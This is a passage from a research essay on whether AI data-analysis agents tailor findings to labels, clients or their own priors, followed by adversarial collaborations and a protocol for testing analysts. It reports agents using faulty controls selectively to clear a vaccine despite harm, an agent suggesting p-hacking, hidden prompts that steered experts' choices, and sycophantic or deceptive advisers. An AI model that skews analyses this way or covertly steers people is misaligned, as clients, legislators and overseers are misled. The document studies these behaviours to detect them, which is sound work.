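Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, looked for such leanings by giving AI agents the same numbers under different labels. Miao and colleagues had assigned beliefs to their agents, but Yang assigned none and did not ask for any particular result.

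### Identical numbers under three labels

In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 synthetic health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The files were identical except for the name of the exposure, which was COVID-19 vaccination, "Exposure X" or regular alcohol use. In a second task, agents had to judge whether fraud had shifted an election margin by more than half a percentage point, using returns labelled as American, Venezuelan or from an unnamed country. In a third, they had to judge whether an invasion would probably succeed. The parties were China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or two unnamed states.

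Yang tested four agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent analysed ten versions of each dataset five times under each label, for 1,800 runs in total.

Separately, Yang measured the agents' prior beliefs, meaning what they thought before seeing any data. Each agent saw two claims at a time, such as "alcohol causes throat cancer" and "COVID-19 vaccination causes throat cancer", and chose the likelier one. Varying the wording and the order gave 162 comparisons per topic. Yang then gave each claim a strength *θ* that best fitted the agent's choices:

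Pr(agent picks alcohol over vaccine) = *e*<sup>*θ*(alcohol)</sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>*θ*(alcohol)</sup> + *e*<sup>*θ*(vaccine)</sup>)

If the two claims have equal strengths, the agent picks each one half the time. If the alcohol claim's strength is higher by 1, the agent picks it 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent of the time. The strengths measure relative belief, so they don't show how likely the agent considers either claim by itself.

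All four agents judged alcohol the most likely cause of throat cancer and vaccination the least likely. They also judged fraud more likely in Venezuela than in the United States, and gave Turkey better odds than China. Their findings mostly leaned toward these beliefs in all three tasks, most strongly in the medical one. When the simulated exposure was harmful, GLM-5.2 found harm in every run where the exposure was labelled alcohol, but in only 12 percent of runs where it was labelled vaccination. A vaccine manufacturer and a group suing it would both usually have received a report clearing the vaccine, even though the data showed harm.

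### How controlling for doctor visits can hide harm

The medical records included the number of doctor visits and medications during the follow-up period after the exposure. The exposure can affect these variables, so controlling for them creates the same problem as analysing only people whom the police have already stopped.

Suppose an exposure damages some people's throats, and the damage both causes cancer and sends people to the doctor:

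| | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged throat, frequent visits | 40 cancers in 400 people (10%) | 10 cancers in 100 people (10%) |
| Healthy throat, few visits | 6 cancers in 600 people (1%) | 9 cancers in 900 people (1%) |
| Everyone | 46 cancers in 1,000 people (4.6%) | 19 cancers in 1,000 people (1.9%) |

The exposure more than doubles the cancer rate. But an analyst who compares people with similar numbers of visits will find no effect, because the comparison removes the effect of the damage that caused the extra cancers.

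The error can also go in the opposite direction. If an exposure made people reluctant to see a doctor, the exposed people who still went often would mostly be sick. Even a harmless exposure would then look dangerous among frequent visitors.

In Yang's main medical data, controlling only for facts recorded before the exposure gave the correct odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. Adding the follow-up variables lowered the estimate, and one method that included them could make the exposure look protective.

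### Separating a reasonable prior from motivated reasoning

People can reach different conclusions from the same data without anyone making a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a dataset is ten times as likely if an exposure is harmful as if it is harmless. If the exposure is alcohol, someone who started out 50 percent sure it was harmful should move to 91 percent. If it is a vaccine, someone who started at 1 percent should move to about 9 percent, and would be right to keep doubting the harm.

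A client who commissions a study usually wants to know what the data in that study show. If the AI analyst has already let its own beliefs influence its conclusion, a reader who weighs the report against similar beliefs counts those beliefs twice. Yang adds that the client may not know what the analyst believes, or may guess wrongly.

Motivated reasoning is a different fault, in which the analyst searches for evidence or judges it selectively to protect a conclusion. To test for this, Yang built a second set of medical data in which the exposure was harmless but controlling for the follow-up variables made it look harmful. An agent might have an honest reason to control for doctor visits when studying vaccines but not alcohol, for example because it thinks people who see doctors more often also get vaccinated more. That reason would apply equally in both datasets. An agent protecting its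 beliefs would instead use the faulty controls for vaccines when they hid harm, and for alcohol when they made the exposure look harmful.

The table shows how often each agent's preferred analysis included the faulty controls.

| Agent | Harmful exposure, labelled alcohol | Harmful exposure, labelled vaccine | Harmless exposure, labelled alcohol | Harmless exposure, labelled vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
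| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 shows the full reversal. Gemini's figures also reverse, but they represent only four of 50 runs in one dataset and six in the other. Claude never used the faulty controls to make alcohol look harmful. In the vaccine runs, it used them two-thirds of the time when they weakened a finding of harm and never when they would have produced one. That difference is hard to explain by a fixed view of how vaccination works.

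The agents' searches give weaker support. After first fitting the correct model to the harmful data, Claude ran an average of 4.5 more commands when the label was vaccine and 1.1 when it was alcohol. Checking a surprising result more thoroughly is good practice, so the extra work isn't suspicious in itself. With the harmless data, the pattern barely reversed, with averages of 1.5 for vaccine and 1.7 for alcohol. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems right.

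Some of the agents' behaviour looks more like the ordinary use of a prior. When the exposure was harmless, Claude's average estimates were nearly identical under every label, but it wrongly inferred harm in 24 percent of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs. It apparently interpreted similar estimates differently depending on what it already believed.

### The most consistent agent was not the most accurate

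GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. Its verdicts varied with the label in the election task, but hardly at all in the medical and invasion tasks. Its reasoning logs show that it often applied a fixed analytical rule whether or not the intermediate results suited its beliefs, which may explain why the label had less effect.

But GPT-5.6 Sol's consistency did not make it accurate. When the exposure was harmless, it wrongly found harm in 26 percent of vaccine runs, 40 percent of Exposure X runs and 32 percent of alcohol runs, an average of 33 percent. Claude's verdicts varied more with the label but were wrong only 12 percent of the time. Claude's beliefs about the vaccine favoured the correct answer, which helped protect it from a false alarm. A client who chose an analyst only for its even-handedness could get the less accurate one.

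### Clearer instructions and narrower choices

Yang then gave GLM-5.2 less analytical freedom without changing the harmful-exposure numbers. One version of the task added a sentence stating that the estimand was the total causal effect of the exposure. Another also made clear that the doctor visits and medications came after the exposure.

| Instructions | Found harm, labelled vaccine | Found harm, labelled alcohol | Gap |
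|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 100% | 88 points |
| Estimand stated | 28% | 100% | 72 points |
| Estimand and timing stated | 46% | 100% | 54 points |

The difference between the average odds ratios for alcohol and the vaccine fell by nearly two-thirds, from 0.41 to 0.15, while the gap in verdicts fell by only about two-fifths. With the estimates much closer together, GLM-5.2 still cleared the vaccine in more than half the runs.

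Yang reports this test only for GLM-5.2, the agent with the largest original gap, so the same instructions might have less effect on an agent with a smaller gap. The client must also already know which controls are wrong to write such instructions. A restaurant association could easily specify headcount instead of hours, but it might not notice that one of its payroll variables was a result of the wage rise.

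An agent can also overlook a written instruction. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. The staff wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent suggested p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. Limits on the agent worked when its output had to pass through code the operators controlled. They were less reliable when they depended on guidance the agent had to find and load, because there was no signal when it failed to do so.

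### Papers with no client

An AI analyst may also have learned what a publishable finding looks like. This could explain why the agent in Gunsilius and colleagues' think tank test favoured a significant result whichever side it worked for.

The economist Scott Cunningham looked for p-hacking in AI research that had no client. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes how he collected 651 papers from the Social Catalyst Lab's APE project, in which AI agents use real data to write complete evaluations of public programmes without human guidance. He had an OpenAI model examine the papers, partly to learn what AI agents think human readers expect from such research.

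A common sign of p-hacking in a large collection of papers is a cluster of results just past the threshold for significance, with too few just short of it. In papers written for no particular client, such a cluster would suggest that the agents had picked up the habit from published research or from instructions about what a good paper should contain, since there was no client to tailor the results to. Commissioned studies could have the same bias, which would favor clients who want to find an effect over those who don't, such as a union hoping to show that a wage rise did not reduce employment.

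### Fifty experts and a coin flip

Yang's agents worked alone, but in practice an expert who questioned the agent's choices might catch a bad one before it reached the client. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested how far experts make their own choices when they work with an agent. Two of the three work at Anthropic, which makes the agent they used, and the third was in its fellows programme.

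Fifty practitioners of causal inference worked with Claude Code on a study for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service for farmers. It would expand the service if the service raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but it hadn't defined productivity.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical choices:

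- measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences) or comparing levels after adjustment;
- estimating the effect for enrolled farms or for the whole membership;
- counting every farm equally or giving more weight to those that produce more.

All the options were defensible. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that any of the choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

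For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without the experts' knowledge. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

The experts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. So an expert was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Experts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

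The agent also had a randomly assigned leaning on the final recommendation, but this had a smaller and less certain effect (17 points, *p* = 0.069). Its leanings on the four analytical choices seem to have mattered more. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, those leanings correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An expert who resisted the agent's view of what the board should do could still have reached the same view by following the agent on which yield measure to use.

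When the experts explained their decisions afterwards, 77 percent repeated arguments that the agent had made, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their choices accurately, so they weren't simply confused about what they had done.

Experts gave similarly misleading accounts of their own judgments before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices on property listings. The prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

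The trial doesn't show that the experts chose badly, since both options were always reasonable and they may have found the agent's arguments persuasive. It was also small, the cooperative was fictional, and the participants had no client of their own or reputation at stake. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for the 86 percent figure, which is a simple count and far from chance, but somewhat more for the borderline results.

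### What a client gets from an expert's check

If the restaurant association hired an economist to supervise an AI analyst and sign the payroll report, a legislator would probably assume from the signature that the economist had decided which workers to count and which comparison group to use. If they worked together as in the trial, the AI analyst would have made most of those decisions, and the economist's explanation would rarely reveal this.

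Herdagdelen and colleagues also studied 11 analysts who chose to do the task without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that 55 percent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. The comparison is rough because the analysts who chose to work without AI may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that experts make fewer serious errors when they work with an agent, even if they also make fewer of the decisions.

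Expertise may help more with errors than with judgement calls. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to examine the agent's work. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. The two results are compatible because experts can recognise an invalid solution but have no mistake to find when the agent makes a defensible choice.

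If an AI analyst tailors its choices to a client, this kind of supervision could therefore pass the tailoring on and make it look more respectable. The trial did not test this directly, because a coin flip, not a client, determined the agent's leanings. But the agent got those leanings from a hidden prompt, and a client that supplied the software could write a similar prompt.

Hiring a second expert would help less than it seems if both experts use the same model. Suppose two economists each follow the agent's leaning 86 percent of the time, independently on every choice. They would make all four analytical choices identically about 33 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if each tossed a coin for every choice. The client might take their agreement as confirmation even though much of it came from the model.

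This is becoming a practical concern. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that 40 percent of surveyed quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents in October 2026, double the share in March. In the same project, Anthropic gave a randomly chosen group of researchers free access to Claude Code. In that group, 39 percent used AI for robustness checks, compared with 28 percent of a control group, so agents may increasingly check analyses as well as run them.

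People can also follow an AI system towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI advisers. Advisers with a hidden aim to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. At least three-quarters of participants still called those advisers helpful. The participants weren't experts examining data, so an economist might well resist a plainly bad argument more often.

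### Sycophantic advice can still correct its user

The evidence so far suggests that a sycophantic analyst will leave a client who hopes for job losses more convinced of them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found the opposite for ordinary decisions. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much to give a stranger. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then either discussed the task with an AI chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to their final decision.

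The chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62 percent favoured the user's initial leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported that leaning. But the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the advice would push the two groups further apart.

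Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot they had instructed to be more sycophantic. This weakened the convergence but did not drive people further apart than having no conversation.

Their explanation is that even slanted advice contains information, and that users who expect flattery discount it. Accuracy improved on tasks with a correct answer. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. People who rarely used AI converged less, perhaps because they were less aware that AI tends to agree with users.

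A restaurant association that asked an AI analyst about its payroll records might likewise learn of an objection it hadn't considered. The association also knows what it told the analyst and can allow for some flattery, but a legislator who sees only the commissioned report doesn't know which way to adjust. The experiment also measured slant in conversation, where a user can still see the opposing 38 percent of the arguments. A report that presents one specification out of a hundred may not include any opposing arguments.

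The convergence is also consistent with the experts' deference to Claude Code. If people with opposite leanings move towards a model's answer, their choices will converge whether that answer is right or wrong. In the tasks with correct answers, Claude Code's influence was mostly good. On a contested question such as the payroll one, the union and the association might move closer together simply because both had adopted the model's prior.

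Clients may also check a report less closely when it confirms what they expected. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) sets out a theoretical model in which this habit leads to sycophancy even though nobody rewards agreement. An association that expected job losses would probably ask its economist to recheck a finding of no losses, but might publish a finding of 4 percent losses without rechecking it.

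## Adversarial collaborations between researchers who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design one study together and agree on the test before they know the results. A client who rechecks only unwelcome findings needs someone else to recheck the welcome ones, and here an opponent does that.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and drafted its original protocol. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman revised the protocol in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), after trying it on a dispute of their own. They presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges that Latham, Erez and Locke had done something similar in 1988.

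### The protocol

The revised procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Instead of writing a critique, a researcher proposes a joint study. If the two sides are far apart, they ask a colleague both of them trust to act as arbiter.
2. They agree on the details of a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind, at least somewhat, and explains how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter records all this.
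3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication.
4. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more.
5. Everyone signs a single article. The arbiter can write up the results and the agreed conclusions, and sides that still disagree add their own discussions, at a length fixed beforehand.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
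7. Everyone works to short deadlines, and the arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish.

For a commissioned analysis, the details in step 2 would have to include the data, the estimand and the specification. Step 6 would have helped in the file-sharing dispute, where one side kept the download records.

Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about how people judge frequencies, and Mellers arbitrated and collected the data. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Some estimated how many of 100 people like her are bank tellers, and others how many are "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group often gave the higher number. This is an error because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Hertwig suspected that some had taken "and" to mean bank tellers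 plus feminists, and predicted that the clearer phrase "and are active in the feminist movement" would remove the error. Kahneman predicted that it would not.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1 (one unrelated group to judge as well) | Experiment 2 (no other group) | Experiment 3 (five other groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
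| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Experiment 1 supported Kahneman, as did Experiment 3, which he proposed, while Experiment 2, which Hertwig proposed, supported Hertwig. If each had run only his own experiment, each could have published a clear confirmation of his view. Together they found that the error depended on whether participants had something else to compare, which neither had expected. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override the stereotype, but they still disagreed about why. A 2021 replication found no support for the ambiguity explanation, according to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

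### Income and happiness

Kahneman later used the method on a better-known question, whether happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey and concluded that it rises only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported a different result, after prompting 33,391 employed Americans on their phones to rate how they felt. Average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. It rose with the logarithm of income, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 made about as much difference as going from $100,000 to $200,000.

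In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), the two sides started by accepting that both results were valid, and Mellers again acted as the neutral party. To explain how both patterns could exist in the same data, they jointly hypothesized that an unhappy minority stops benefiting from extra income at some point while everyone else continues to benefit. They also specified that the flattening should appear at about $100,000, the earlier study's threshold adjusted for inflation.

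They tested this on Killingsworth's data by calculating how steeply happiness rose with log income at different points in the happiness distribution.

| Point in the distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 30th percentile | 1.33 | 1.21 |

The hypothesis held. Happiness flattened only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above $100,000 (*p* = 0.023 at the 85th percentile), which neither side had predicted. The average had looked like a steady rise partly because the flattening and the faster rise offset each other.

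The Gallup questions had caused much of the conflict. They asked people whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment or worry during much of the previous day, and high earners averaged 89 percent of the maximum score for positive feelings. Researchers could therefore use the answers to identify unhappy people, but not to distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth and colleagues point out that "unhappiness stops falling at $75,000" would have been a fair summary of the same numbers, because readers would have understood it to describe unhappy people. The 2010 conclusion that happiness stops rising seemed to apply to everyone.

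In their original studies, both sides had also assumed, without checking, that the whole distribution of happiness moves together as income rises, so neither would have challenged this in an ordinary exchange of critiques. They noticed the assumption only because they had to explain both results at once.

Contrary to the 2001 protocol, one of the adversaries, Killingsworth, analysed the data, which were also his own. Deaton did not take part, and the paper warns readers not to assume that he agrees. The effects are also small. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, and the flattening is a small change within that range.

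### Two theories of consciousness

A larger collaboration followed the protocol more strictly and ended with less agreement. It compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. In global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, information becomes conscious when a network that relies heavily on the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. In integrated information theory, from Giulio Tononi and colleagues, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and supporters expect to find that network mainly at the back of the brain.

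*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, which both camps signed. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people who were looking at faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They used one of three techniques on each person, including electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients.

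| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees? | The front of the brain must hold it | The back is enough, and the front adds nothing | Both areas distinguished faces from objects. The back also showed which way a face was turned, but the front mostly did not |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Steady activity at the back throughout | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration. At the front, bursts were common at the start but almost absent at the end |
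| Which areas synchronise? | Front and back, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | The measure chosen in advance supported neither. An exploratory one found brief links, including some to the front |

Each theory therefore failed at least one test that its supporters had approved. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and let each side write its own discussion.

Tononi's camp considered its first two predictions confirmed and suggested that sparse electrode coverage might explain the missing synchrony. Only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. The concern is reasonable, but everyone knew in advance that doctors place such electrodes for medical reasons.

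Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture at the Collège de France, said that the burst missing when the image disappeared was not a core prediction of the workspace theory. The 2023 protocol, as he quotes it, did predict such a burst, but only "if this offset is consciously detected". He argued that participants had probably stopped attending to the image by then. A follow-up experiment he ran with Lucia Melloni, a leader of the neutral team, and others gives him some support. People responded more slowly to a sound when an image appeared, which suggests that the image had occupied their attention, but its disappearance had very little effect. His explanation may be right, but the qualifying clause had made the prediction much easier to abandon. The two sides could have avoided this problem by agreeing beforehand how to check whether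 people noticed the image disappear.

Dehaene also objected that steady activity at the back was an easy success for his rivals, because visual neurons respond to images even under general anaesthesia. Outsiders made similar complaints about the whole test. The neuroscientist Anil Seth wrote in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) that the predictions did not test either theory's core claims, though he thought this was unavoidable if the theories were to be compared at all. The New York Times (2025) reports that 124 researchers signed an open letter in 2023 criticising the experiment and calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

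Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, describes a paper by Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale, who complain that both theories survived largely intact because their supporters can reconcile almost any result with them. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the theories again in monkeys and mice.

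The two camps may also have shared a mistake. The design assumed that people were conscious of each image for as long as it stayed on screen. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), two members of the collaboration, Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, question the underlying idea that waking experience is a continuous stream. If they are right, the experiment tested the theories using a mistaken assumption about when people were conscious of the images, one that neither camp had reason to dispute at the time.

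### What participants say, and what can go wrong

Clark, Tetlock and two colleagues make the general case for adversarial collaboration in *Keep your enemies close*. They argue that an opponent, unlike open-science rules such as preregistration, can stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect their favourite theory by refusing to accept those definitions. In *Assume a can opener*, Clark, Isch and colleagues add that opposed teams are especially valuable where the policy stakes are high, which would include most of the commissioned research discussed so far.

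The best evidence on how these projects go comes from *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), which reports responses from 29 researchers in 13 projects. Most said their project was harder than usual, and most thought the work was better. About 34 percent reported that someone had changed their mind, 24 percent that nobody had, and the rest that it was complicated. No participant said the results favoured the other side. Arbiters, who could see what each team would have done alone, thought separate studies would often have produced confident and contradictory findings.

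These answers are probably too favourable. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Clark and Tetlock also promote the method. They founded a project to arrange such collaborations, according to Clark and Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*.

One obstacle is the time and labor these collaborations require. The consciousness project began in 2018 with 42 scientists and published its main results seven years later, long after most legislators would have needed an answer. For commissioned research, refusal to participate may be a bigger obstacle. A restaurant association that can order several studies and publish the most favorable one gives up that advantage if it agrees to a joint test. Isch and colleagues suspect that researchers who doubt their own theories are the least willing to take part.

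Two sides that do take part may settle on a test that neither expects to fail. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses the remedy, a severe test, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. By that standard, the consciousness project was lenient in places, because a theory could pass by succeeding on one feature of the images, such as whether they showed a face or an object, even if it failed on others.

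Kahneman did not expect the adversaries to convert each other. "People don't change their minds," he said in a lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*. Seth answers that other people might change theirs. That may be enough for commissioned research, since the person who most needs to learn something is usually the legislator, not the union or the association.

### Two AI analysts and a minimum wage

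AI analysts would remove much of the effort that adversarial collaborations require. But in Miao and colleagues' 2026 experiments on opposed beliefs, the agents worked separately and never saw each other's plans. The results therefore measure how far the agents disagreed, not whether an agreed plan would have reduced their disagreement.

Research on AI debate comes closer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. However, the debaters could quote a story that contained the answer, whereas quoting a payroll file can't settle which comparison group is right.

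For the payroll question, a joint analysis could work like this:

1. The union and the association each instruct an AI analyst, and jointly appoint an arbiter, preferably an economist whom neither has hired before. The arbiter holds the records and checks where they came from, including who owns the restaurants.
2. The analysts agree on an estimand, such as the percentage change in total hours worked in the state's restaurants one year after the rise.
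3. They see only the records from before the rise. Each proposes a comparison group and criticises the other's. The arbiter settles what they can't agree on and fixes the final specification.
4. Both clients sign a rule for interpreting the result.
5. The arbiter runs the agreed code on the full records and applies the rule.
6. Each analyst may request one further analysis, which the report labels as an afterthought. Each then writes a short conclusion, and the arbiter publishes everything.

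Suppose both clients accept that a loss of 1 percent is the smallest that matters. The rule might then be:

| 95 percent confidence interval for the change in hours | Agreed reading |
|---|---|
| Entirely above −1, such as −0.8 to 0.0 | Counts against the association |
| Entirely below −1, such as −3.5 to −1.5 | Counts against the union |
| Includes −1, such as −2.2 to 0.2 | Leaves the question open |

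The clients have to sign because an AI analyst has no reputation to lose, so its promise means little. The arbiter applies the rule because the AI might leave it out of its conclusions, as Claude Code often did with its own decision rules in Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration study.

Two models trained to be agreeable might also accept a weak test within minutes, whereas human adversaries may argue for months over a definition. The arbiter could check for this by repeating the negotiation several times and swapping which analyst speaks first. If the plan changes substantially, the analysts did not settle on it for good reasons.

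### Errors that both analysts share

Both clients might well use the same model, and comparing their estimates wouldn't reveal an error that it makes for everyone. In the invented payroll runs, if a joint plan ended the tailoring, both analysts would estimate −2, which still overstates the loss by 1.5 points. A reader would probably take their agreement as confirmation of that estimate.

For example, both analysts might make the mistake of controlling for staff turnover, which the wage rise itself can change. Assigning one analyst to the union's side directs it to look for errors that exaggerate job losses, but doesn't make it better at recognising them. If each analyst misses a particular flaw 20 percent of the time and their misses are independent, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. If they miss it because of something both learned in training, both will miss it close to 20 percent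 of the time.

Using models from different developers should help, but perhaps not by much. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

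An AI arbiter built on the same model would have the same blind spot. A human arbiter who knows the subject might not, especially one with access to records that neither client supplied, as Card and Krueger had in the New Jersey dispute.

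## How to test an AI analyst for tailoring

Before two AI analysts start work on a joint payroll study, the arbiter might want to know whether either tailors its findings. Anyone who can pay for a few hundred runs can test this. As in the forensic experiment, the tester gives every analyst the same files, randomly assigns each one to a client, and compares the answers across clients.

### Matched clients

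Most of the prompt should be identical in every run. For the payroll question, it would describe the files and ask for the percentage change in total hours worked in the state's restaurants one year after the wage rise, a 95 percent confidence interval, and a verdict on whether the rise reduced employment. One further line would introduce the client and vary between runs. It would have one version for the restaurant association and one for the union at each of the four strengths of cue described earlier, from the client's name alone to a demand for a result.

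The two versions need the same length, tone and grammar, so "we want to show that the rise reduced employment" pairs with "we want to show that the rise did not reduce employment". Bertran and colleagues' prompts did not match, because only the convinced analyst's client had a publication at stake. A gap between that analyst and the sceptical one could therefore have come from the belief or from the stakes. A single name can also carry associations, so using several unions and several employers' groups is safer.

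The wording of the question can be a cue. Asking whether the rise "reduced" employment suggests that it did, so in half the runs for each client the question should be whether employment held up.

Two comparison groups help show which client changed the findings. One group gets a prompt that doesn't name a client. The other works for a body with no stake in the findings, such as the state's statistics office, in case having any client at all makes an analyst more careful or more eager.

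### Three kinds of data

| Data | How to make it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with a known effect | A program generates payrolls with a 2 percent fall in hours built in | Which client's findings are further from the truth |
| Simulated, with no effect | The same program with the fall set to zero | How often each client receives an effect that does not exist |
| Real | Records from an actual wage rise | Whether the gap appears where nobody knows the answer |

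A single no-effect dataset may contain a pattern by chance, which every analyst could then find. The tester should therefore generate a new dataset for each round of runs and use it for every client in that round.

Simulated records also have to look real. Tidy data would leave the analyst fewer choices and might make the simulation easier to detect. Gunsilius and colleagues often noticed agents reacting to unusual features of simulated data. Allen and Peterson deleted 3.4 percent of the observations in their hospital data, blanked 4.6 percent of the prices, and removed about 15 percent of the hospital departments. They also added seasonal swings and permanent price shocks unrelated to the mergers.

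If the test uses real data from a famous dispute, the model may already know the published answer. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' analysts recalled the findings of the football red-card study instead of analysing the file. If an analyst did this with the New Jersey restaurant data, the association and the union would both receive Card and Krueger's conclusion, and the tester would mistake memory for even-handedness. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the New Jersey data and asked for the most statistically compelling result, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. That may be a steady analytical habit, but with data this well known it could also be recall.

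Bertran and colleagues dealt with this by including less familiar datasets and reversing the hypothesis of the programming trial. Allen and Peterson disguised their data more thoroughly by relabelling hospitals as shops, but that wouldn't suit every cue. If the payroll file were relabelled as shop revenue, the name "restaurant association" would no longer hint at a preferred answer. For the weakest cue, the tester has to keep the topic and change identifying details such as the state, the years, the chains and the dollar amounts. A real state that few economists have studied is a better replacement than an invented one, which would look like a test. Afterwards, in a separate session, the tester can show the model the disguised file and ask where it comes from.

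### What to record

The final report alone can't show where a client's influence entered, so the tester needs a record of each stage.

| Stage | What to record | What would suggest tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The quantity named in the report and the one the code calculates | Hours for one client, headcount for the other |
| Specifications tried | Every model fitted, with its estimate and standard error | One client's analysts rarely try the neighbouring state |
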